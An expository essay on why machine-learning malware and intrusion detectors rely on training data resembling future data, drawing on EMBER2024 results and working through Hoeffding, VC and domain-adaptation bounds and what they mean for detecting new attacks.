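# Why machine learning depends on the future resembling its training data, and what that means for new attacks

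## Training data, future data and new attacks: the basic terms

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a program derives a rule from examples that already carry the right answer and applies it to new cases. Spam filters, fraud alarms, programs that read medical scans, and many programs that detect malicious files work this way. People trust such a rule because it did well on cases whose answers they knew. They are assuming that new cases will resemble the old ones in the respects that the rule uses. This assumption is least reliable in security, because attackers want the rule to fail.

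### A detector and its test score

A file detector receives a file and labels it harmless or malicious, and a network detector does the same for connections. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) published *EMBER2024*, a dataset covering more than 3.2 million files for building file detectors, along with several detectors of their own. The files came from VirusTotal, a service that runs users' submissions through about 70 antivirus products. The team selected new submissions each day and looked up the antivirus verdicts again at least 90 days later, which gave the antivirus companies time to correct early mistakes. They labeled a file malicious if five or more unrelated products flagged it and harmless if none did, and they discarded the rest.

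The learning program works on a list of 2,568 numbers that describe the file, rather than on the file itself. These numbers, called features, include the file's size, how often each byte value occurs in it and how many digital certificates it contains. By convention, x stands for the list of features and y for the label.

The training set is the collection of labelled examples from which the program derives its rule. Here it holds 2,626,000 files from 52 weeks, September 2023 to September 2024. Joyce and colleagues used LightGBM, a program that builds decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features; the answers lead to an end point, or leaf, which raises or lowers the file's suspicion score. LightGBM built 500 trees of 64 leaves each, one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. The hypothesis class is the set of rules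 a learning algorithm can choose from, in this case every rule that 500 such trees can express. This class was limited by the requirement that each leaf cover at least 100 training files. LightGBM therefore could not give a separate leaf to a malware family with five or fewer known members, and the dataset has 3,124 such families.

The test set consists of labelled examples not used in training. It holds 606,000 files from the following 12 weeks, half of them harmless and half malicious. The error rate is the share of these files that the detector labels wrongly. A detector catches more malware if its owner accepts more false alarms, and a single error rate doesn't show this trade-off. At the setting where the detector flagged 1% of the harmless files (its false positive rate), it flagged 94.48% of the malicious ones (its detection rate). That comes to about 3,000 false alarms and 16,700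 missed attacks, or an error rate of 3.3%.

### Independence and stationarity

In *Transcending Transcend*, a study of how malware detectors age, Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) attribute much of machine learning's success to one central assumption, that training and test data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Identically distributed" means that every example comes from the same probability distribution, so the odds of meeting any given kind of file are the same for the last example as for the first. "Independent" means that one example has no influence on which example comes next. If p(x, y) is the probability of features x with label y, the probability of a whole i.i.d. sample is the product p(x₁, y₁) × p(x₂, y₂) × … × p(xₙ, yₙ), with the same p throughout.

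Malware can violate the independence assumption even without any change over time. Criminals can send out thousands of slightly altered copies of one program. A detector that recognises one copy will probably recognise them all, so recognising a thousand may be little better evidence of its accuracy than recognising one. For this reason, Joyce and colleagues dropped any file that closely matched another file from the same week. They did not compare files across weeks, so the test set could still have contained near-copies of training files.

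Stationarity is a weaker condition for time series. *ARIMA models*, a set of University of New Mexico lecture slides, defines a series as stationary if the joint distribution of any run of successive values, from time t to time t + s, does not depend on t. Every i.i.d. series is stationary, but the values in a stationary series can also depend on one another. For example, traffic on a link between two machines that run day and night could be stationary. A busy minute tends to follow a busy minute, but the odds of a busy minute are the same this month as next. A long record of such a series is usually a good guide to its future, though it has to be longer than an i.i.d. record would, because neighbouring minutes provide overlapping information.

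Office traffic with a fixed weekly cycle is not stationary hour by hour, because Monday at ten looks nothing like Sunday at three in the morning. But if every week follows the same pattern of probabilities, the sequence of whole weeks is stationary, even though the hours within each week differ and depend on one another. Engineers call such a series cyclostationary. *UGR’16* (Maciá Fernández, Camacho and colleagues, 2018) presented four months of traffic records from an internet provider to help others build detectors that use the cycle. As an illustration, the paper compared two simple alarms, one with fixed limits on traffic volume and one whose limits moved with the usual volume for the hour. It measured them by ROC AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless event; guessing scores 0.5. The fixed limits reached 0.70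 and the moving limits 0.75. This is a small gain from a toy example, but it shows that a model can cope with change that follows a regular schedule.

Sources differ on whether to call such change "drift". *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) reserves the word for unforeseeable change and treats hot summers and cold winters as part of what a model has to learn. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey, discusses seasonal recurrence alongside other kinds of drift.

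### Three ways the data can change

Call the distribution of the training examples P and the distribution of the inputs that the detector meets in use Q. Any difference between P and Q is a distribution shift. Probability theory offers two ways to split a joint distribution:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

Here p(x) is how common each list of features is, p(y) is how common each label is, p(y | x) is how likely each label is for a file with features x, and p(x | y) is how common each list of features is among harmless files or among malicious ones. The standard types of shift differ in which of these probabilities change.

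Covariate shift is a change in p(x) while p(y | x) stays the same. Suppose an update to a widely used software library changes the requests that both harmless and malicious programs make to the operating system. *Optimized Deep Learning Models for Malware Detection under Concept Drift* (2023) lists such updates among the sources of change in malware data. The correct label for any particular list of features has not changed, but the detector now receives lists that were rare in training, and its rule for those may be little better than a guess.

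Label shift is a change in p(y) while p(x | y) stays the same. For example, malware becomes more or less common, but harmless and malicious files each look as they did before. The EMBER2024 detector would meet a large label shift on its first day in use, because its makers fixed the share of malware at one half. If one file in a thousand on an office network were malicious, then out of a million files the detector would catch about 945 of the 1,000 malicious ones and raise about 9,990 false alarms. Fewer than one in ten of its alarms would be correct, compared with 99 in 100 on the test set, yet its error rate would fall from 3.3% to about 1%. Both changes would come entirely from the lower share of malware. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that p(y | x) can change under label shift, and it does in this example, because a suspicious-looking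 file is less likely to be malicious where malware is rare.

Concept drift, in the strict sense, is a change in p(y | x), so that the correct label for a given input changes. Barbero and colleagues give the example of a new malware family whose features are indistinguishable from those of harmless applications. A set of features that used to indicate a harmless application now often indicates malware, but the detector still labels it harmless.

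Whether a change counts as covariate shift or real concept drift can depend on what x includes. Barbero and colleagues mention that a request to read the phone's contacts is suspicious in a torch app and ordinary in a messaging app. If the features record the request but not the app's purpose, identical inputs can deserve different labels, and the proportion of each label can change over time. If the features also include the purpose, the same history might count as covariate shift. This may explain why papers disagree about which kind of change occurs in malware detection. *Optimized Deep Learning Models for Malware Detection under Concept Drift* holds that change in this field affects only the distribution of the inputs, while *ADAPT* (2025), a study of detectors that retrain on their own predictions, attributes real concept drift to the constant evolution of malware.

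The categories also overlap. If features separate harmless from malicious files perfectly, an increase in malware changes p(x) and p(y) but not p(y | x) or p(x | y), which meets the definitions of both covariate shift and label shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) removes this ambiguity by requiring that p(x | y) also change in covariate shift. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) reports that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. An operator who notices a change in the incoming files therefore needs outside knowledge to decide which kind it is. Partly because it is so hard to tell how much of the damage each kind of shift causes, security researchers tend to call every kind "concept drift", and both Barbero and colleagues and *ADAPT* do so.

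### How new is a new attack?

A "new" attack can have at least four degrees of novelty. The least novel is a new copy of a known attack, where the same program, identical or nearly so, appears on another victim's machine. Next is a variant, a known attack that has been altered but still does most things the same way. A new family is a separate piece of malicious software, though it may well use familiar methods. A new technique is a way of attacking that appears nowhere in the training data. Researchers have long included some of this novelty in their tests. The network dataset for the 1999 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest, had 24 types of attack in its training data and, according to Maciá Fernández and colleagues, another 14 that appeared only in the test data.

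A detector can score well overall almost regardless of how it performs on the rarer degrees. Of the 303,000 malicious files in the EMBER2024 test set, 2,709 (0.9%) belonged to 75 families that had at least ten files there and none in the training set. Catching all of these files rather than none would change the detector's overall detection rate by less than one percentage point. Smaller new families and files without a family name add an unknown amount to that share. By contrast, 12 large families supplied 34% of all the malware in the training and test sets combined.

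Joyce and colleagues therefore tested the new families separately, mixed with the harmless test files. They measured precision, the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over all possible detection rates. It fell from 0.997 on the full test set to 0.899 on the new families, and they conclude that the detector performs well on derivatives of old families but clearly worse on novel ones. However, malware made up half of the full test set and under 1% of the second mix, and rarer malware lowers precision for any detector, as in the office example. The published figures do not show how much of the fall comes from this difference rather than from novelty.

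The classifier did worse on a third group of files, the dataset's "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal flagged at first. When these were mixed with the harmless test files, average precision was only 0.572, even though malware was more than twice as common as in the mix with the new families. The ROC AUC, which does not depend on the mix, fell from 0.997 on the full test set to 0.954. This means the chance that a random harmless file is rated more suspicious than a random malicious one rose from about 0.3% to 4.6%. Age cannot be the main reason, because the challenge files come from the whole 64 weeks, most of which the training set also covers.

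Whether a detector catches an attack depends on whether the attack has the features that the detector uses. An attack with a new family name can therefore be easy to catch, while one that appeared during the training period can be hard. Here, an attack variant shares those features with known attacks and a novel attack lacks them, so the same file can be a variant for one detector and a novel attack for another.

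### Signatures, anomalies and zero-days

Misuse detection means matching activity against descriptions of known attacks. The classic description is a signature, a rule that an analyst writes to fit every instance of one attack, such as a characteristic string of bytes in a network message. A classifier trained on labelled malware also does misuse detection. It learns its description of known attacks from examples, and that description is much looser than a signature, so the classifier can catch variants that no analyst has described.

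An anomaly detector learns a profile of normal activity and flags departures from it, so it needs no examples of attacks. But as Maciá Fernández and colleagues note, these detectors normally treat "anomalous" and "malicious" as equivalent, although they are different. They therefore flag an unusual backup at midnight and miss an attack that resembles ordinary work.

New attacks are popularly called "zero-days", but the term has a narrower meaning. NIST's *zero day attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, defines it as an attack that exploits a previously unknown vulnerability in hardware, firmware or software. SNIA's *zero-day vulnerability*, from a storage-industry glossary, specifies that the flaw is unknown to the vendor, who would have to fix it. VITA's *Zero-day (zero-hour) attack or threat*, from the technology agency of the state of Virginia, uses the term more loosely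 and also includes flaws for which no fix is available. None of these definitions mentions what a detector can recognise. An intruder may get in through a flaw that nobody knew about and then install a stock piece of ransomware, and a detector that can recognise the ransomware has a fair chance of stopping it.

There is some evidence on how often this sort of luck happens. Holm (2014), in *Signature Based Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Attacks*, ran 356 severe attacks against Snort, a network detector that relies on signatures, using an old set of rules. For 183 of the attacks, the rules predated any knowledge of the attack. Snort detected a mean of 17% of these, compared with 54% of the 173 attacks that the rules should in theory have covered. After examining how easily attackers could evade the rules responsible and how prone those rules were to false alarms, Holm gave a conservative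 estimate of 8.2% for the zero-day detection rate. Esler (2013), a Sourcefire employee, wrote in a mailing-list post, *Zero day attack protection*, that the team behind Snort's rules found "quite often" that an existing rule already covered a new vulnerability, but he gave no figures. Holm's results show that signatures sometimes catch zero-days, though 17% is too low to rely on, and that a detector can also miss many attacks that are not new.

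A detector's owner needs to know how well it will work on inputs that nobody has seen. If those inputs come from the same process as the test files, a good test score, such as 94.48% on twelve weeks of files, gives the owner mathematical grounds to expect fairly good results.

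## Why a test score predicts future error when nothing changes

These grounds come from the mathematics of averages. A detector's test error is the average of many results, each scored 0 if right and 1 if wrong, and the average of many independent results is seldom far from its long-run value. Estimating an error rate from a test set is the same problem as estimating how often a bent coin lands heads by tossing it many times. The theorem below limits how far off the estimate is likely to be. It holds whatever the files look like, as long as the test files and the future files are independent draws from the same distribution.

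### The guarantee for one finished detector

Take a detector whose makers finished it before they looked at the test set. For test example number i, let Zᵢ be 1 if the detector gives the wrong label and 0 if it gives the right one. The test error is the average of Z₁, …, Zₙ. The true error, L, is the probability that the detector mislabels a new example from P, and nobody can observe it directly. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability (Pr) of a large gap between the two:

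Pr(|test error − L| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

The proof is short and shows where each half of "i.i.d." is used. It follows Seldin (2025), *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, a University of Copenhagen textbook. Let λ be any positive number, and let E stand for the average over all the test sets that P could produce.

1. The test error exceeds L by ε or more exactly when e^(λ·Σ(Zᵢ − L)) reaches e^(λnε). A quantity that is never negative and has average m reaches a level c with probability at most m/c. The probability of such a gap is therefore at most E[e^(λ·Σ(Zᵢ − L))] / e^(λnε).
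2. The exponential of a sum is a product with one factor e^(λ(Zᵢ − L)) for each example. The average of this product equals the product of the averages. This line uses "independent".
3. Every Zᵢ has the same average, L, which is also the detector's error rate on future examples. This line uses "identically distributed". Each Zᵢ − L therefore averages zero and varies over a range of width 1, and a lemma of Hoeffding's then limits the average of each factor to e^(λ²/8).
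4. Multiplying the n factors and dividing by e^(λnε) gives e^(nλ²/8 − λnε). This is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²).
5. The same argument covers a test error that falls below L by ε or more. Adding the two probabilities gives the factor of 2.

If we set the right-hand side equal to δ, the accepted risk of a misleading test set, and solve for the gap, we get ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n). With 10,000 test examples and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the gap is at most about 1.4 percentage points. Halving this bound takes four times as many examples.

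The 95% is a probability over random draws of the test set. If many teams each drew their own 10,000 examples, we would expect at least 95% of them to measure a test error within 1.4 points of L. A team whose error fell outside that range could not tell from its test set alone.

For the 606,000 test files of EMBER2024, the formula gives a gap of only 0.17 percentage points around the error rate of 3.3%. The detector's complexity doesn't affect this gap, because its 500 trees were complete before the test and so count as one rule. The formula contains only n and δ, and nothing about malware. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) point out in *Statistical Learning Theory* that the theory makes no assumption about the form of P and does not require anyone to know it. It does require P to stay fixed and the examples to be independent.

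### What fails without each assumption

If test examples aren't independent, a larger test set may not help at all. Seldin asks readers to find identically distributed variables, each either 0 or 1, whose average always misses the true mean by at least one half. One answer is to toss a fair coin once and copy the result n times. Likewise, if a detector misses half of all malicious programs, a test set of 10,000 copies of one randomly chosen malicious program will show an error of either 0% or 100%.

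Partial dependence has a smaller effect. If the EMBER2024 test files came in groups of ten near-copies, and the detector always treated the files in a group alike, the 606,000 files would be equivalent to 60,600 independent ones. The gap would widen from 0.17 to 0.55 points, which is still small. So near-copies across weeks, which Joyce and colleagues did not remove, are a fairly minor problem for the overall score.

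How people collect examples also matters. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf consider it safe to treat images of handwritten digits from many writers as independent. They contrast this with drug discovery, where laboratory tests are expensive and chemists choose carefully which compounds to test, so the labelled compounds are not a representative sample of any larger group.

If the examples are independent but not identically distributed, the calculation still works, but the test error approaches the average of their individual error probabilities. Suppose a detector's error rate is 2% in each of the first six weeks of a test and 4% in each of the last six. With equal numbers of files each week, the error measured on a large test set will be very close to 3%. That figure is accurate for the twelve weeks as a whole, but no single week had that error rate, and the thirteenth could have any error rate.

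Future inputs must also come from the same distribution. Seldin gives the example of a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied to Twitter, where its accuracy may change dramatically. The EMBER2024 test set differs by design from what a detector in use would receive, because it leaves out doubtful files that only a few antivirus products flagged. The test score therefore provides no direct evidence about how the detector would perform on those files.

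Sometimes the model causes the change. Seldin describes a program that learns from past traffic to predict congestion on a network link. If operators reroute traffic in response to its predictions, the predictions stop being true. In all these cases the deployment distribution Q differs from P, and a limit on the error under Q needs an extra term for that difference.

### Choosing among many rules

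Hoeffding's inequality applies to a rule chosen without looking at the examples used to measure its error. Training breaks this condition because the program searches its hypothesis class for a rule that does well on the training set. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition based on one trial shot each. With enough poor archers, one will probably hit the bullseye by luck.

In a second example from the textbook, a program has to predict from a student's ID number whether the student was born on an even or an odd day. The university has 2n students, the training set contains n draws from them, and the hypothesis class includes every possible assignment of "even" and "odd" to the IDs. The program can always find a rule with no training errors. But the training set covers at most half of the students, and the program can only guess for the rest, so its true error is at least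 one quarter.

For a finite class, the remedy is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the class contains M rules, then

Pr(some rule's measured error is off by ε or more) ≤ 2M·e^(−2nε²)

If that event doesn't happen, every rule's measured error is within ε of its true error, including the rule the program picks. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives n = ln(2M/δ) / 2ε². With a million rules, a gap of 2 percentage points and 95% confidence, about 21,900 examples are enough. A single rule would need about 4,600 for the same gap and confidence. Searching a million rules therefore takes less than five times as many examples, because n grows with the logarithm of M.

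The same calculation applies to a test set that a team uses more than once. If the team tests a decision-tree detector and a neural network on the same files and keeps the one with the lower error, the winner's score is no longer an unbiased estimate, as Seldin stresses, because the test set helped to choose it. But the bias is usually small. If the team fixes twenty detectors in advance and compares them on 10,000 examples, the guaranteed limit on the gap between test error and future error grows from 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, use the small effect of selection to explain why researchers have overfitted popular benchmarks so little despite reusing them for years.

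### Infinite classes and VC dimension

Many hypothesis classes are infinite. For example, a rule that flags every file with a suspicion score above t is a different hypothesis for each value of t. The union bound gives no useful limit on the error when M, the number of hypotheses, is infinite. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis solved this problem by counting only the different ways the hypotheses can label a sample. On n files with different scores, the possible thresholds produce only n + 1 patterns of labels. Two thresholds that produce the same pattern have the same training error, so the training data can't be used to choose between them.

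The VC dimension of a class measures how fast the number of patterns can grow. It is the size of the largest set of examples that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. The thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, because a threshold can flag or pass any single file, but no threshold can flag the lower-scoring of two files and pass the other. Rules that separate two classes by a straight line on a plane have a VC dimension of 3, and rules that use a flat boundary with d features have a VC dimension of d + 1. The class of all assignments of birthdays to IDs has a VC dimension equal to the number of students, so no sample of students is large enough to restrict it.

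If a class has VC dimension d, it can produce at most nᵈ + 1 patterns on n examples. This number grows much more slowly than 2ⁿ, the number of all possible patterns, once n is well above d. The rest of the proof uses an imaginary second sample of n examples from the same distribution. A rule whose training error is too low by ε will probably have an error on the second sample that exceeds its training error by at least ε/2. The class can label the 2n examples together in at most (2n)ᵈ + 1 ways. For each way, a random division of the examples into two halves produces a gap of ε/2 or more with probability at most e^(−nε²/8). Every division is equally likely because the examples are i.i.d., so this proof needs both assumptions as well. Adding up the probabilities gives the VC bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class satisfies

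true error ≤ training error + √(8·ln(2((2n)ᵈ + 1)/δ) / n)

The bound proves that learning from an infinite class is possible, but it is often loose. For example, flat boundaries over the 2,568 features of EMBER2024 have VC dimension 2,569. If the 2,626,000 training files are treated as i.i.d., the bound at 95% confidence allows a rule's true error to exceed its training error by 35 percentage points. A separate test set of 606,000 files measures the same rule's error to within 0.17 points. The VC bound is looser because it has to hold for the worst distribution and for every rule in the class at once, whereas the test set only has to measure one rule. In practice, people base their confidence in a detector on the test set.

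Goldblum and colleagues use a bound that replaces the size of the class with the length, in bits, of the shortest program that expresses the chosen rule. Simpler rules therefore get tighter guarantees. With a million training examples and a rule that fits into 1,000 bits, the bound allows a gap of about 1.9 points. Such bounds can give useful numbers even for neural networks with more adjustable parameters than training examples, because many trained networks compress well.

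### Data that depend on their own past

Samples in network traffic and other time series are not independent, but learning from them can still work if the dependence fades over time. Stationarity, which keeps the probabilities the same over time, is not enough. If someone tosses a coin once and copies the result forever, the series is stationary, but its average never approaches the true mean. The additional condition is mixing, which *Contrastive learning of strong-mixing continuous-time stochastic processes* (2021) explains as the requirement that samples become "almost independent" after a short time.

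The most common version uses a coefficient β(k), which measures how much the past of the series still affects the probabilities k steps later. In a simple case where the process starts from a known state, β(k) is the distance between its distribution after k steps and its long-run distribution, averaged over the starting states. The series is β-mixing if β(k) falls to zero as k grows, so the copied coin, whose β(k) never falls, is not β-mixing.

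The proofs cut the series of N values into 2μ blocks of a values each, so N = 2μa. Taking every second block leaves gaps of a values between them, so if β(a) is small, these μ blocks behave almost like independent draws. The blocks in between form a second such set. *Multi-distance Support Matrix Machines* (2018) therefore uses μ instead of N as the sample size in its bound, and reduces the accepted risk δ to δ − 2(μ − 1)β(a) to allow for the dependence that remains.

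Suppose a detector labels each minute of traffic on a link, and β halves with every minute. Half a million consecutive minutes, nearly a year, make 20,000 blocks of 25 minutes, so μ is 10,000. For one fixed detector, the 95% gap is about 1.5 points, the same as roughly 10,000 independent minutes would give. Dependence here reduces the effective sample size by about 98%, although the block method is cautious and the real loss may be smaller.

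An operator also has to know or assume how fast β falls, since the bound takes that rate as given. If traffic has a weekly cycle, each observation is a whole week, so a year provides only about fifty observations, even before accounting for dependence between weeks. A guarantee for such traffic needs either a very long record or stronger assumptions.

According to *Mixture of Online and Offline Experts for Non-stationary Time Series* (2022), Yu (1994) derived the first of these results, for classes with a finite VC dimension, and Kuznetsov and Mohri later extended the theory to non-stationary series. Their results depend on how much the distribution changes over time. Results for mixing series therefore don't require independent observations, but they still require some link between the past and future distributions.

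### No free lunch

These bounds guarantee only that a learner's measured error will be close to its true error, which could be 50%. The no-free-lunch theorems show that, without assumptions about the problem, no learner can do better on average than guessing on inputs it has not seen.

For example, suppose a detector describes each file by three yes-or-no features: whether it has a valid signature, whether it is compressed and whether it connects to the internet. There are 8 possible inputs, and the training set covers 5 of them. Every signed file in it is harmless and every unsigned file is malicious. Each of the other 3 inputs, one signed and two unsigned, could be harmless or malicious, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to label them, and all 8 agree with the training data.

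A sensible learner follows the signature and predicts "harmless, malicious, malicious". It gets all three right in one of the 8 completions, two right in three, one right in three, and none right in one. That is 12 correct predictions out of 24. A learner that predicts the opposite each time also gets 12, and so does any other learner. Goldblum and colleagues credit Wolpert (1996) and Schaffer (1994) with the general theorem that, averaged over all yes-or-no labelling problems, every learner is 50% accurate on unseen examples.

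The usual reply is that real problems are not spread evenly over all the possibilities. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) objects that assuming an even spread already means assuming that training data are no evidence about the labels of other inputs. Any uneven spread can give one learner an advantage. If the completion that follows the signature has a probability of 30% and the other seven have 10% each, the sensible learner will be right 60% of the time on the unseen inputs and the perverse one 40%.

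Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data depart greatly from the even spread. They measure this by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. Almost no strings can be shortened much, and at most about one in a million can be shortened by even 21 bits. Yet trained neural networks compressed the labels of standard image collections, and of most of the tables the team tried, far below the size that random labels would need. The team could reject with extremely high confidence the idea that the image labels were random.

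This also explains why the theorem is consistent with Hoeffding's inequality. If labels were random, a large test set would show an error near 50%, and the inequality would correctly imply that the true error is probably close to that figure. A detector's 3.3% error on hundreds of thousands of new files is strong evidence that its problem has structure and that its learning program found some of it.

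### Inductive bias

A learner that generalizes beyond its examples must prefer some predictions about unseen cases to others. The assumptions behind this preference are its inductive bias. A limited hypothesis class is one kind of bias, and a preference for simple rules within a large class is another. The minimum leaf size in the EMBER2024 detector amounts to an assumption that patterns with few examples are not worth a separate rule. This makes the detector less likely to learn chance patterns, but also less likely to learn real patterns that appear only in small malware families.

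Goldblum and colleagues find that a preference for simplicity helps with very different problems, so they reject the common argument that the no-free-lunch theorems are a reason to design a special learner for each one. They rearranged tables of data on advertising clicks and airline delays into the shape of images and gave them to networks designed for pictures. Although these tables have no spatial structure, the networks still fitted the correct labels more readily than random ones, and the resulting bounds accounted for most of the networks' test performance. The language model GPT-3 also favored number sequences with short descriptions, and so did untrained language models.

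A general preference for simple rules is still an assumption about which rules are true. In the example with 8 inputs, "unsigned files are malicious" is the simplest rule that fits, and it is wrong about any signed malware among the unseen inputs. A test set drawn from P checks the assumption only for the kinds of input that P produces. Goldblum and colleagues separate the no-free-lunch question from failures on inputs from a different distribution or from an adversary, so their evidence that real data are simple does not show that a detector will recognise a new attack. The theorem does not prove that the detector must fail, either. Its success depends on whether the new attack fits the pattern that the learner, because of its bias, generalised from the old ones.

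### Hume's problem

Goldblum and colleagues trace the question to the philosopher David Hume, who asked in 1748 what justifies the belief that past patterns will continue. The fact that they usually have continued can't justify this belief without assuming it. The no-free-lunch theorem is a related mathematical result, since a learner can use past labels to predict new ones only if it assumes some connection between them.

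Statistical learning theory replaces the vague assumption that the future will resemble the past with a more exact one, though it does not solve Hume's problem. For a finished detector and an i.i.d. test set, test error predicts future error if future files come from the distribution that produced the test files. An operator can check part of this later by comparing the detector's error on newly labelled files with its test error. If the two agree month after month, the operator has good evidence that the detector still works, but relying on it for the next month requires the same assumption again.

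## How far error can grow when the distribution changes

Suppose the owner of a detector has measured its error on files from the training distribution P and wants to know its error on the deployment distribution Q. Researchers call this problem domain adaptation. A program learns from labelled examples of one distribution and has to make predictions about another, for which it has few or no labels.

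### The domain-adaptation bound

The standard bound comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from one group's email and then serves a new user. For every rule h in the hypothesis class,

error of h under Q ≤ error of h under P + ½d + λ

A test set estimates the error under P. The divergence d measures how much the inputs from P and Q differ, based on how often rules in the class disagree about them. Half the divergence is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules, between how often the two rules disagree under P and how often they disagree under Q. For example, if the class consists of thresholds on a suspicion score, thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8 disagree about the files that score between 0.6 and 0.8. If 5% of files fall in that range under P and 12% do under Q, half the divergence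 is at least 0.07.

The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, under P plus under Q, that any single rule in the class can achieve. It is large if no rule in the class works well on both distributions. Call the rule with the lowest total h*. The proof takes three steps:

1. Under Q, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. Its error is therefore at most the error of h* under Q plus the frequency of disagreement under Q.
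2. Since h and h* both belong to the class, they disagree under Q at most ½d more often than under P.
3. Under P, h and h* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so the frequency of disagreement is at most the error of h plus the error of h*.

Adding these up gives the bound, because the two errors of h* sum to λ. Steps 1 and 3 use the triangle inequality, where the distance between two rules is how often they disagree. If a detector has a test error of 3.3%, half the divergence is 7 points, and λ is 2 points, then its error in use is at most 12.3%.

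### What unlabelled data can measure

The divergence doesn't depend on labels, so an operator can estimate it from raw inputs. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues mark every training input 0 and every deployment input 1, then train a classifier to tell them apart. Half the divergence is 1 minus the sum of the best classifier's error rates on the two kinds of input. If it mistakes 40% of each kind for the other, the result is 0.2. For the bound above, the classifier must be one that marks the inputs on which some pair of the original rules disagrees. Finding the best classifier is computationally intractable for most classes, so people approximate it.

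An estimate from samples also needs a margin for chance. With m unlabelled inputs from each distribution, a class of VC dimension V and an accepted risk δ, the bound grows by

4√((2V·ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m)

Estimating the difference between the two distributions from samples adds to the bound on error. With a million inputs from each distribution and 95% confidence, it adds 2.3 percentage points for classifiers that apply a threshold to a single feature. For classifiers with flat boundaries over the 2,568 features of EMBER2024, it would add 138 points with 606,000 files from each distribution, which makes the bound useless because error can't exceed 100%.

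An operator cannot estimate λ from unlabelled data, because λ depends on the correct labels under Q. With plenty of labelled deployment files, the operator could estimate λ, but could also measure the detector's error directly. With only a few, a learner can minimise a weighted sum of α times the error on deployment examples and 1 − α times the error on training examples. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues prove that this sum differs from the error under Q by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ). A larger α reduces the harm from the mismatch between P and Q, but makes the learner depend more on the small deployment sample.

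### A shift that the inputs do not reveal

The divergence can be tiny while λ is close to its maximum. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows this with points on a line, at positions 0 to 2N − 1. Training examples come from the N odd positions, all labeled 0, and deployment inputs come from the N even positions, all labeled 1. The class consists of thresholds that label every position below t as 1 and the rest as 0.

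Two thresholds label the positions between them differently. Odd and even positions alternate, so any stretch of the line contains at most one more of one kind than of the other. The fractions of training and deployment points that fall in the stretch therefore differ by at most 1/N, and the divergence is 2/N.

A threshold that labels every odd position correctly can be no higher than 1, so the only even position it can label correctly is 0. Raising the threshold to get another even position right makes another odd position wrong. The lowest total error, λ, is therefore 1 − 1/N. With N = 1,000, half the divergence is 0.001 and λ is 0.999. The learner finds a rule that makes no training errors but is wrong on at least 99.9% of deployment inputs. This is still a pure covariate shift, because each position has one fixed label.

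Thresholds can't distinguish odd positions from even ones. Adding the rule "label 1 if the position is even" lowers λ to 0. But it also raises half the divergence from 0.001 to 1, because the new rule and "label everything 0" give different labels on every deployment input and the same label on every training input. The bound allows an error of 100% with or without the extra rule.

A better algorithm would not help either. Suppose the labels of the even positions are either all 1 or all 0. The learner receives the same data in both cases, labelled odd positions and unlabelled even ones. Any rule it produces misclassifies each even position in exactly one of the two cases, so the rule's error rates in the two cases add up to 100%. Therefore, for any learner and any amount of data, some labelling gives an error of at least 50% with probability at least one half. This is one of the two impossibility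 theorems of Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, and it shows that learning can fail even when covariate shift holds and the inputs are similar. Error can therefore rise by a large amount even when a monitor finds no change in incoming files.

### Importance weighting

When P and Q overlap, an operator can correct for a covariate shift by counting some training examples more than others. Let e(x) be the probability that a rule is wrong on input x, which a covariate shift leaves unchanged. Then

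error under Q = Σ Q(x)·e(x) = Σ P(x)·[Q(x)/P(x)]·e(x)

The error under Q is thus an average over training inputs, with each input x weighted by Q(x)/P(x). Suppose that scripts make up 1% of the training files and 20% of the files in use, and that a detector mislabels 10% of scripts and 2% of other files. Its error under P is 2.08%. Giving each script a weight of 20 and every other file a weight of about 0.81 gives its error under Q, 3.6%. A learner can also use these weights in training, so that mistakes on scripts count more.

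The method fails for inputs that never occur under P, because there are no examples to weight. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) therefore requires that every input that can occur under Q can also occur under P. Inputs that are rare under P are also a problem. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) considers learners that make no training errors, and assumes that any set of inputs with probability at least ε under Q has at least r times that probability under P. To keep its error under Q below ε, such a learner needs slightly more than 1/r times as many examples as it would without a shift. In the script example r is 1/20, so it needs at least 20 times as many. If r is 0, the theorem gives no guarantee, however many examples there are.

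The weights also require a sample of deployment inputs. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a family of problems in which every learner that ignores such inputs fails, no matter how many labelled training examples it has. This happens even though each deployment input is at least half as common in training as in deployment.

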